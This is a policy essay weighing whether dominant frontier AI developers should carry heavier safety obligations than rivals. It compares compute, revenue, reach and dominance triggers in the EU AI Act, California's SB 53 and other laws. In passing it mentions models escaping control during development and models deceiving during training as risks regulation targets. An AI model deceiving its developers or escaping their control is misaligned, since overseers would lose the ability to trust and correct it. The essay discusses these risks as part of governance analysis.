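# Should dominant frontier AI developers carry heavier safety obligations than their rivals?

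## What the question asks and the ways a developer can be large

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The European Union and three American states now place safety obligations on some of these companies. A safety obligation is a legal duty meant to prevent harm from a model, such as testing it for dangerous abilities, reporting incidents, protecting it from theft or letting outside auditors examine it. Lawmakers largely agree on what these duties should contain, but much less on which companies should carry them.

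Suppose two companies release equally capable models, one used by hundreds of millions of people and the other by a few thousand. Should the law require more of the company with the popular model? If the danger is that a model could help an attacker break into a hospital's computer network, popularity seems irrelevant, because an attacker needs only one account and can open it with either company. If the danger is a flaw in the model's medical advice, the popular model will do far more damage because far more people will ask it for advice. The popular company can presumably also pay for audits that would use up the small company's budget. A rule that binds only one of two competitors also changes how they compete, and it is hard to predict which one would benefit.

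### Four meanings of "dominant"

A developer may be "dominant" because it has the most capable models, the largest revenue or spending, the most users, or market power in the sense of competition law. Each of these could describe a different company. In December 2026 the leading developers are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). Meta and xAI compete with them in the United States, and the Chinese companies Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu are somewhat behind.

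Which developer has the most capable model depends on the week and the test. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations into a single index. Google led it on 28 October (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Twenty days later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The next day, Google's newest model entered in third place (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Fable 5.2 and Astra also held the top two places in a separate index kept by the research group Epoch AI (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

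Ordinary users ranked the models differently on Arena, a website where people vote between answers without knowing which model wrote them. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first and Fable 5.2 seventh in the Arena ranking for the week of 16 November. Such votes measure preference more than ability, so the Artificial Analysis and Epoch indexes are the better guide for a safety regulator. Even so, a rule that bound "the most capable developer" would have had to switch developers within three weeks that autumn.

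Revenue is hard to compare across developers because they count it differently. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) gave third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic includes sales made by its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share in some channels, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). The same article gives OpenAI an operating loss of $10.9 billion for the quarter, which implies operating costs of roughly $21 billion. OpenAI is therefore about twice as large by spending as by revenue. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) put revenue at Google's parent company, Alphabet, at $127.58 billion for the same three months, but about half of that came from search.

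OpenAI has the most users. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* compares the companies' own counts with estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, which applies one method to every app. The two can differ widely. In May 2026 Google announced 900 million monthly users for Gemini, while Sensor Tower estimated 662 million.

| Developer | Capability rank, Artificial Analysis, November 2026 | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Users, company's latest count | Monthly users, Sensor Tower, May 2026 |
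|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st | about $17 billion | none published | 245 million |
| OpenAI | 2nd | $10 billion | 1.2 billion a week | 1.1 billion |
| Google | 3rd | $127.58 billion (all of Alphabet) | 1 billion a month | 662 million |

Anthropic tops the capability ranking and reports more revenue than OpenAI, but by the only like-for-like estimate it had less than a quarter as many users. The gap may have narrowed since, because Claude's mobile audience grew about seventeenfold, from a small base, in the year to August 2026. Counts of app users also exclude people who use a model through another company's product. When OpenAI announced that it had passed one billion active users, it said more than two million businesses also used its models, CTV News reported.

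The table omits market power because no count can measure it. In competition law, dominance is the power to act largely independently of competitors and customers. A dominant firm can raise its prices or worsen its terms and keep most of its business because its customers lack good alternatives. A supplier with fifty customers may have this power, while a service with a billion users may lack it if they could all switch quickly. OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra 20 per cent below the model it replaced, which is weak evidence that the company faces pressure from rivals, since dominant firms sometimes cut prices to drive rivals out.

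### Four legal switches

Lawmakers can base a different kind of rule on each of these meanings, and the rules start to apply at different times and to different companies.

A capability trigger applies a rule based on what a model can do, or on a proxy for that. The European Union's AI Act has such a trigger. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes, the Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model above a low threshold to provide technical documentation and a copyright policy. Once a developer has used 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model, it must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The European AI Office can designate a model below that level, formally placing it in the more heavily regulated group.

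A size trigger depends on the company's revenue or spending. California's SB 53 combines the two approaches. According to the Center for Data Innovation, it defines frontier models by the number of computing operations used to train them but applies its strictest rules only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue.

A reach trigger depends on how many people or businesses use a service. Europe already has one for websites and apps with a great many users, which the law calls "very large online platforms". Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who ran workshops on how to define frontier AI, reported a proposal to treat models similarly, based on how integrated into society they have become. They listed this as one possible addition to a threshold based on training, and thought none of the possible additions was perfect.

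The dominance test requires the most work from the regulator. Officials must first decide which products compete with one another, then judge whether one firm can ignore the competition, and then defend that judgement in court. European telecom law uses an equivalent test under the name "significant market power". A developer cannot know that it is dominant until an authority has said so, whereas it can work out for itself whether it has crossed a threshold for training operations, revenue or users.

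The four triggers can give different results for the two companies from the beginning. A capability trigger covers both as soon as their models exist. A reach trigger covers only the company with the popular model. A size trigger probably does the same, unless the other company has a rich parent and the law counts the parent's revenue. A size trigger can also take effect late. SB 53 uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a start-up could release a very capable model and stay outside the strictest rules for months. A dominance trigger might cover neither company if their customers can easily switch between them.

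### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

Nobody can measure what a model can do before it exists, and tests for dangerous abilities are slow and disputed even afterwards. Lawmakers have therefore turned to training compute, which is easier to count. It is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers carry out to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The similar abbreviation FLOPS usually means operations per second.

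A language model consists of numerical parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. During training, computers feed it text in small pieces called tokens, compare its prediction of each next token with the real one, and adjust the parameters to reduce the error. Each parameter takes part in about six operations per token: a multiplication and an addition to make the prediction, and roughly four more to work out the adjustment. That gives a common approximation,

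C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. (In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N counts only those.) A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text needs about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which puts it just over the European line.

The case for using training compute is that models tend to become more capable as developers add data, parameters and compute. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* bases its argument for a compute trigger on that pattern. Toner and Fist add that compute is fairly easy to define, measure and verify. A developer can also estimate it before training starts. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, judged it the most suitable measure then available for identifying models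 that deserve further scrutiny. This supports using compute only as a first filter. Under the approach described in Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, regulators would have every model above the threshold tested for dangerous abilities and would restrict only those whose results justified it.

Compute costs money, so a compute threshold also works as a size threshold. Toner and Fist, writing when the largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, saw the automatic exemption of small developers as an advantage of such a threshold. The exemption lasts only as long as capability stays expensive. Once a small company can match last year's best model on a small budget, a rule about capability and a rule about size no longer cover the same firms, and lawmakers have to specify which they mean.

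Training compute can mislead in other ways. A model's abilities also depend on the computing power that runs it after training and on its scaffolding, the surrounding software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) drew on this to argue that thresholds tied to a model's characteristics may soon go out of date. Training compute can also be undercounted. In distillation, a developer trains a large "teacher" model and uses its output to train a smaller one with little compute, so a narrow count would leave out the teacher. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends including the teacher, and warns that leaving out abandoned branches of training would let developers hide much of their work from oversight. Toner and Fist point to a precedent in banking, where an American duty to report transactions above $10,000 led many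 customers to split large payments into smaller ones.

Outsiders mostly have to estimate training compute. CSIS cites Epoch AI's figures for May 2026, which put about fifteen models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations and three above 10^26. Two of those three were from xAI and one was from OpenAI. Neither Anthropic nor Google had a model in the top group, though by November their models ranked first and third on the Artificial Analysis index. Some large models may have lacked an estimate. Either way, a regulator who relied on public figures would have missed two of the three leading developers.

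### Safety obligations and competition obligations

Safety obligations protect the public from harm. In nearly every scheme CSIS compared, the developer writes a plan for managing severe risks, publishes at least a redacted version, assesses each model for dangerous abilities and takes measures against those it finds. Most schemes also include incident reporting and security against theft. In California, a developer typically has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury. Legislators disagree more about compulsory outside evaluation. Illinois requires it, while California and New York dropped it from their bills before enactment.

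Competition obligations protect rivals and customers from a powerful firm. A telephone company that owns the only wires into people's homes may have to lease them to competitors at a regulated price. An app store may have to stop favouring its owner's apps. Nearly all experience with asymmetric regulation, which binds some firms in a market more tightly than their competitors, concerns duties of this kind.

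That experience transfers only in part, because the two kinds of duty exist for different reasons. Competition obligations address harm that arises from a firm's dominance. If a small telephone company refuses to share its wires, its rivals can use someone else's, so it makes sense to leave the small company alone. But a dangerous model is dangerous even if its developer is small. A telecom regulator that burdens the leading operator also wants customers to move to its competitors, but if a safety regulator burdens the leading AI developer and users move to a competitor with weaker safeguards, the policy may have made the public less safe.

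The more practical lessons apply better to AI. Telecom and platform regulators have learned how long designation takes, how hard firms fight it in court, and whether firms invest less or hold back products once they have extra duties. An AI regulator would face the same problems whatever the purpose of the duties.

### The four positions

Some hold that equally capable models should carry equal duties, regardless of who makes them or how many people use them. Others propose, as the Carnegie Endowment paper does, regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful models, with company size determining who is covered. A third group would keep the same minimum duties for everyone and add more for the most widely used developers, arguing that the harm from a failure grows with the number of people it reaches. Opponents of such tiers argue that special duties for the leaders cause entrenchment,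 meaning they make a leading firm's position harder to challenge.

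## The case for the same duties on every model of equal capability

Supporters of equal duties argue that safety obligations should depend on a model's capabilities, regardless of which company built it. If two models would give an attacker the same help in making a biological weapon, they endanger the public equally, so their developers should have to take the same precautions, even if one is a giant and the other a start-up.

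*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) laid the groundwork for this approach. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper defines frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely, such as letting a non-expert design and make a new biological or chemical weapon. The definition uses "could" because developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and many precautions have to start before anyone knows. As a first filter, the paper suggests training compute, perhaps 10^26 operations, which was probably more than any developer had used by then. The definition contains no test of revenue or number of users. The paper describes it as too imprecise to serve as a legal definition.

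Their case for regulating developers also explains why a developer's size might not matter. Training the best models of 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars, but using a finished model cost very little, so far more people could misuse such a model than could build one. After Meta let approved researchers download the parameters of its LLaMA model in February 2023, people posted them on several websites within a week, so the number of official users was a poor guide to who had the model. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) add in *Catastrophic Liability* that a model can be dangerous even before its release, since someone may steal it or it may escape control during development.

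However, equally capable models are only roughly equal in hazard. A developer that guards its model badly creates more danger than a careful one with an equally capable model. A developer that releases its model's weights may also create more danger, because anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards. Someone who believes that duties should follow hazard can consistently ask more of both developers because of how they handled their models, regardless of how much they earn.

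### What an exemption costs the public

A company has too little reason to take a precaution when it pays for the precaution but strangers would suffer the accident. Economists call such harm to third parties an externality, and safety law deals with it by requiring the precaution. A death or a damaged power grid does society the same harm whichever company's model contributed to it, so a lighter rule for small companies works like a subsidy. The small company keeps the money it would have spent on safety, and the public bears the extra risk.

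The size of that subsidy depends on the expected harm:

expected harm = probability of an accident × damage.

Suppose, with invented figures, that two equally capable models, one from a dominant developer and one from a smaller rival, each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of enabling an attack that does $50 billion of damage. The expected harm from each is $50 million a year. Testing, monitoring and security cost $15 million a year per model and cut the chance of an attack by 80 per cent, which averts $40 million of expected harm for a net gain of $25 million. If the law exempts the smaller developer, that developer saves $15 million a year and the public bears another $40 million of expected harm.

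The calculation leaves out the number of users because one successful attacker is enough. Leaving it out also assumes that attackers are not a random sample of each company's customers. If they were, the more popular model would have more of them and a higher probability of an attack. But someone planning a serious attack is likely to compare models and choose whichever capable one has the weakest safeguards. Exempting the small company could therefore push its probability well above 1 in 1,000 and undo part of what the large company's precautions achieved.

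The result changes for everyday failures. Suppose each model has a 1 in 10 chance per year of giving flawed medical advice that goes unnoticed for a while, at an average cost of $2 per user. One model has 500 million users and the other has 5,000. The same $15 million package again cuts the probability by 80 per cent.

| Per year | Catastrophic misuse, either company | Medical flaw, 500 million users | Medical flaw, 5,000 users |
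|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.1% | 10% | 10% |
| Damage if it happens | $50 billion | $1 billion | $10,000 |
| Expected harm | $50 million | $100 million | $1,000 |
| Expected harm averted for $15 million | $40 million | $80 million | $800 |

Equal duties would make the small company spend $15 million to avert $800 of harm. The reasoning that supports identical precautions against catastrophic misuse therefore supports scaling precautions with the number of users when the danger is bad advice. Some cheap duties, such as warning users about a known flaw, would still make sense for every developer. Other harms, such as fraud, fall in between. A single fraudster with a chatbot does limited damage, so total losses depend on how many fraudsters use the model, and a popular model may well have more.

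The argument for equal duties is thus strong for biological weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of control, and much weaker for ordinary mistakes.

### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act comes closest to putting this view into law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, describes the Act as regulating general-purpose models "according to their capabilities". The heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which chiefly means models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. Since capabilities are hard to measure directly, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities. The burden of showing that such a model is not dangerous falls on its provider, the company that puts it on the European market under its own name, rather than on the regulator.

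The presumption, which appears in full on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, contains no test of revenue, staff or market share. (The Commission can also designate a model partly because of its reach among business users.)

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The extra duties of evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity then apply. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and the security measures must protect both the model and the hardware that holds it.

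Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some paperwork requirements below the threshold, but they have the same duties as other providers above it.

A provider that thinks its model poses no systemic risk can send its arguments with the notification. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, it has to show that the model is an exception because of its own characteristics. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If it rejects them, the duties count from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so a provider gains no time by objecting. A provider whose model the Commission has designated individually can ask for a reassessment after six months, but needs new reasons. Neither procedure exempts a company for being small.

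These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require a provider to reduce risks and, as a last resort, have a model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The fixed amount is higher for any company with turnover below €500 million, so a provider with turnover of €50 million could in principle be fined 30 per cent of it, while the largest companies could be fined at most 3 per cent.

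Enforcement has so far been gentle. The European Commission calls technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice". On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about recent safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

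The letter's signatories also complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. If officials can check only the best-known companies, a law that sets the same duties for everyone will in practice constrain the leaders more.

Governments can also favour smaller companies without writing a size test into the law. The Commission is reviewing the threshold for "systemic" AI models, partly because models have advanced so much since lawmakers chose it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies.

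### Equal standards among the companies covered

Anthropic (2026) proposed in its June *Advanced AI Framework* that a government agency review developers, "holding all covered models of equivalent capabilities to the same standards". But the framework excludes smaller companies, since it covers only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

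The two provisions are compatible because the revenue and spending limits determine which developers the law covers, while the equal-standards provision governs how the agency treats those developers. Anthropic lists the equal-standards provision among several possible safeguards against an agency abusing its powers. Under it, the agency could not favour or burden a covered developer for reasons unrelated to its models' capabilities or evaluation record. Fines would still grow with revenue, but the provision would seem to rule out extra duties for the covered company with the most customers, which would suit Anthropic as one of the market leaders.

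The combination matches duties to hazards only while small companies cannot build dangerous models. Anthropic bases its limits on its "current understanding" of what training such models requires. It accepts that the necessary compute may fall and that a capability threshold may then make sense. Until lawmakers made that change, a company with $400 million in AI revenue and a $900 million research budget could release a model as capable as Anthropic's and remain exempt. Under the European presumption, the same company would have the full set of duties.

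### Companies that cannot afford the precaution or the damage

Much of the cost of safety work is fixed. Testing a model for help with biological weapons takes about the same effort whether the developer has ten customers or ten million. The hypothetical $15 million package would take 0.15 percent of OpenAI's $10 billion in quarterly revenue, but half the annual income of a start-up that earned $30 million a year. Equal duties could drive such a company out of business, and the public would lose its product.

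Suppose the start-up's model is worth $60 million a year to the public after ordinary costs. If the law exempts the company, the public gains that $60 million but bears $50 million of expected harm, for a net gain of $10 million. If the duties force the company to close, the public gains nothing, so here an exemption is better than a duty the company cannot meet. But if the government pays for the $15 million package, expected harm falls to $10 million, and the net gain is $35 million after paying for the package. Paying for the precaution is better than exempting the company whenever the precaution averts more harm than it costs. Anthropic's framework already includes government or pooled funding for outside evaluators, although the purpose of that funding is to keep them independent of developers.

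A small company may also be judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay the full damages for which it is liable. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, explains that this caps the company's liability at what it can pay. Victims bear the rest, and the company has no financial reason to prevent losses above the cap.

If there were no safety rules but courts made companies pay for whatever harm they caused, a company with more than $50 billion to lose would face an expected liability of $50 million a year from the $50 billion attack described above. The package would cut that by $40 million and cost $15 million, so the company would buy it voluntarily. A start-up with $200 million can lose only that much, so its expected liability would be $200,000 a year. The package would save it $160,000 and still cost $15 million, so it would not buy it. On these figures, a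 company needs at least $18.75 billion at stake before the threat of a lawsuit is enough to make it buy the package.

Lawsuits deter small companies least, so rules that apply before any harm occurs are most necessary for them. A legislature that took this seriously might demand more of small companies than of large ones, for example by requiring proof of insurance. Insurers may not offer it, though. Friedman discusses insurance for AI catastrophes as something that might become available.

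The gap between large and small companies' ability to pay for the harm they cause matters less as the damage grows. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and argues that no AI company could pay for a catastrophe on that scale by itself. Every developer is therefore judgment-proof for the worst outcomes, and the case for rules that apply before harm occurs covers all of them. The case for stricter rules on small companies is strongest for harms that a large developer could pay for and a small one could not.

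Friedman would make all frontier developers jointly cover any damages that the responsible company could not pay, rather than impose stricter rules on small companies. Each company's share would depend on how risky it is, which a formula might estimate from its training compute, model size and AI revenue. Each company would then have a financial reason to watch its competitors, including the small ones.

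## The case for covering only large developers

All three American states with frontier AI laws reserve their heaviest duties for large companies. The laws address catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and models that escape control, and a small company's model can be as dangerous in these ways as a large company's. Supporters of covering only large developers therefore have to explain why small companies should be exempt from those duties.

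*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper from July 2025, proposes that a law should apply to companies based on their own characteristics, such as how much they spend on AI research, and then regulate their risky activities as a whole. Dean Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House science office. He has since moved to OpenAI, as Ziosi (2026) notes in *Trust but Verify*, and OpenAI has an obvious stake in which developers the law covers.

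The obvious alternatives are to regulate models or uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan think rules on uses would burden far too many people. Their example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI involved in decisions about jobs, credit or health care. An employer might have had to write one just for advertising a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the ad. Users are also badly placed to find flaws that arose during training, such as a tendency to deceive.

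### How compute thresholds go out of date

The objection to regulating models is mainly an objection to using training compute as the trigger. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a later amendment added a minimum training cost of $100 million. OpenAI released o1 that same month. Many people had expected the next advance to come from a much larger training run, but OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to make o1 reason at length before it replied.

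The longer o1 could reason, the better it did on many tasks. Its ability therefore depended partly on inference compute, the computing power a model uses while answering, which a threshold based on training compute doesn't count. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it would almost certainly have fallen below the SB 1047 threshold. A few months later, another small model, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in both subjects.

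A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many companies, because those well behind the frontier will cross it as computing gets cheaper. The regulator will then have to supervise them too. So far, the threshold's failure to cover leading developers looks more serious. In May 2026, public estimates still put no model from Anthropic or Google above 10^26 operations.

Distillation and abandoned stretches of training already make the operations hard to count, and Ball and Ramakrishnan raise further questions. If a model keeps learning after its release, all the computing that runs it might count as training. If a covered model produces a new, more efficient design, the developer could use that design to train a successor below the threshold. Lawmakers can answer all of these questions, but states may answer them differently, so a model could count as a frontier model in one state but not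 in another.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, partly settles which compute counts towards a threshold. It counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. This matters more than it once did because the later work has grown. It took about 1 per cent of total compute when lawmakers first proposed compute thresholds, and industry observers put it at 10 to 20 per cent by 2025. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations in the initial run and the later work makes up 15 per cent of the total. The total is then 9 × 10^25 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.06 × 10^26, which exceeds SB 53's threshold of 10^26 only because the later work counts. The definition does not mention inference compute or the compute used to produce synthetic training text.

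Instead of using a proxy, a legislature could regulate any model that shows a dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan advise caution, partly because researchers disagree about how to measure such abilities, which are hardest to assess during training. They also warn that this approach could discourage careful testing, because a developer that tested its models might bring itself under the law, while one that never looked would stay outside it. To address this, the European Union lets officials designate models below the threshold. That helps only if the officials can recognise a dangerous model, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that governments have enough people who can.

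### Risks that come from the company

Some dangers have little to do with the properties of a particular model. A foreign government could steal an unpublished training method and use it to build its own powerful models. An unvetted employee could sabotage the systems that keep a model contained. A company could quietly abolish the internal committee that reviews risky decisions, or trade on financial markets with a powerful model it never releases.

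Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer whose strongest model can act on its own for long periods but lacks secret knowledge about biological weapons, while a weaker model has that knowledge. Testing each model separately might reveal little danger, but someone with access to both could do a great deal of harm. A team of small models working in parallel raises the same difficulty, since each may fall far below a compute threshold.

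One argument for regulating AI developers as companies is that they resemble banks. American law regulates banks largely as institutions, because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. It regulates medicines one by one, because what a manufacturer does after a pill leaves the factory seldom makes that pill more dangerous. A frontier developer is more like the bank because it changes its models and safeguards all the time. Regulating the company also removes the need to define a "new" model. The regulator can require regular reports on dangerous abilities in anything the company is training, storing or running, and a further report before any major decision that adds risk.

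This is a good argument for rules about how companies behave, but it does not support exempting small ones. A start-up with forty employees also has secrets to steal and staff who might betray it, and it may well guard against both less carefully than Google does. Ball and Ramakrishnan treat what triggers the rules and what the rules require as separate choices. A law could apply to any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and regulate the whole company. They call this a possible intermediate step, although it would keep some of the drawbacks of counting compute.

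### Scarce regulators and a billion-dollar trigger

The reasons for sparing small companies are mostly practical. Few officials understand frontier AI, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the shortage to last even if governments spend more. The two counted only five to ten American companies at the frontier in 2025. Suppose an agency has 40 specialists and needs eight to review one company's safety work properly. It can then watch five companies closely. If the law covers 20 companies and the agency treats them alike, each gets two specialists, which is too few to find much.

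Bullock (2026) notes in *Congress Should Do Something* that Illinois requires outside audits of large developers, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor. He expects auditors to compete by causing their customers as little trouble as possible. Preventing that would take detailed rules and close supervision, and he doubts that the Illinois government can supply either for technology companies in other states.

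An agency with too few specialists to inspect every frontier developer could still collect short reports from all of them and send its specialists wherever the reports look worst. A staff shortage is therefore a reason to inspect selectively. It justifies exempting developers only from duties that take up officials' time every time they apply, such as a licence or a resident inspector.

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is only illustrative. Including planned spending means that the law would cover a fast-growing company once it set its budget, before it had used the money to build a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the list of companies at the frontier to change much more slowly than the list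 of models, so legislators would rarely have to revise the test. They also think a high threshold would leave start-ups free to experiment and would reduce the pressure towards market concentration.

How persuasive this argument is depends on what the duties are for. The two authors think the main task of regulation, at least for now, is to find out what the dangers are. The companies that spend the most will probably meet new dangers first, so a regulator that wants to learn should watch them, and it loses little by ignoring the rest. But if a duty is meant to prevent an attack, exempting a small company with an equally capable model leaves the public exposed to all the harm the precaution would have averted. A billion-dollar trigger is therefore easier to defend for disclosure rules than for rules on security or testing.

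### Subsidiaries, and dangerous models behind the frontier

Ball and Ramakrishnan answer two objections to their proposal. One is that a developer could split its research among several subsidiaries so that none spent $1 billion. They reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with this kind of evasion. Courts can "pierce the corporate veil" and hold a parent company responsible for a subsidiary. Labour law can treat several companies as one employer if they operate as one enterprise, and banking law has tests for who controls whom. With so few companies at the frontier, an attempt to hide one would also be easy to notice.

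SB 53 counts the revenue of a developer's "affiliates" together with its own. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. A large minority investor may not count as an affiliate, however. If it doesn't, a small developer could get most of its money and computing power from a technology giant and still count as small under the law.

They are more troubled by the other objection, that dangerous abilities might spread until models well behind the frontier could help many people build biological weapons. They concede that regulating the biggest spenders might not be enough then, but maintain that it would still be necessary, because the most advanced models would pose dangers of their own, such as sophisticated deception during training. If only a manageable number of companies behind the frontier could make models with dangerous abilities,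 a separate set of company rules might cover those companies.

Beyond that, they admit they have no very good answer. Strict limits on who may have or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close international cooperation. They put more hope in making hospitals, power grids and other infrastructure harder to attack, partly with the help of frontier models. The case for a size trigger therefore depends on the prediction that small or lagging developers will not soon have models that could cause a catastrophe. If that prediction is wrong, the rest of the argument gives no reason to leave their models unregulated.

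In the findings that open SB 53, the California Legislature also acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

### What SB 53 requires of whom

In his veto message for SB 1047, Newsom objected that the bill did not protect the public against risks from small developers. According to MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again*, Senator Scott Wiener responded by applying some duties in his next bill, SB 53, to every frontier developer. SB 53 also followed *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. The report had outlined the approach that Ziosi calls "trust but verify," in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and the government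 checks what they disclose.

SB 53 has two tiers of developers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer must also pass the $500 million revenue test, so revenue alone does not bring a company under the Act.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|
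| Safety framework | No duty | Write, publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks; review it yearly; publish and justify material changes within 30 days |
| Report with each new model | Release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the developer | Summaries of risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators |
| Models in internal use | No duty | Summaries of risk assessments to the state, normally every three months |
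| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Nothing further |
| Public statements | No false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk | No false or misleading claims about following the framework |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation; notice of employees' rights | An anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the employee |
| Fines under the Act | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

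Most of the Act's duties on small frontier developers are weakly enforced, because its section on civil penalties names only large developers. A small developer must report an incident, for example, but the Act sets no fine for failing to do so. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue a developer of either size, and the Act leaves remedies under other laws intact. Otherwise, small developers' compliance depends largely on goodwill.

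The fines are small for large developers and do not increase with company size. The maximum of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer that has just crossed the $500 million threshold. For OpenAI, it is about 0.0025 per cent of annual revenue at the company's third-quarter 2026 pace. A company of that size would have to commit many serious violations before the fines mattered to it.

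The Act also sets few standards for the quality of a safety framework. A developer must describe, among other things, how it assesses dangerous abilities, protects its unreleased models from theft, handles incidents and manages the risks of internal use, and must then do what it described. Bullock reports that xAI, which is large enough to be covered, complied with a bare-bones document that describes its precautions only in general terms. He sees no realistic way for California to demand as much detail as xAI's competitors provide.

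The revenue test is also hard to reconcile with the reason the California Legislature gave in its findings, which was to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier". The compute threshold already excludes most companies behind the frontier. The revenue test further exempts companies that have trained a frontier model but do not yet earn much from it.

A better justification is that such companies cannot afford the full duties. There is a hint of this in the Act, which requires a state agency to recommend changes each year so that the upper tier keeps covering "well-resourced" frontier developers. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists the criteria, which favour simple definitions that outsiders can verify and that a company can apply to itself before it starts training. Revenue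 meets all three criteria reasonably well, but it is a poor measure of resources. A start-up that has raised $2 billion but is not yet selling anything has plenty of money for safety work and no revenue.

### The other American laws and proposals

New York has followed California with the RAISE Act, and Illinois with SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It defends required disclosure as the right start for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. CSIS notes that Michigan and Massachusetts have similar bills.

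Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the state laws and finds that all four define large frontier developers, frontier models and catastrophic risk similarly. Unlike the state laws, the draft counts a company as a frontier developer only if it has more than $50 million in revenue.

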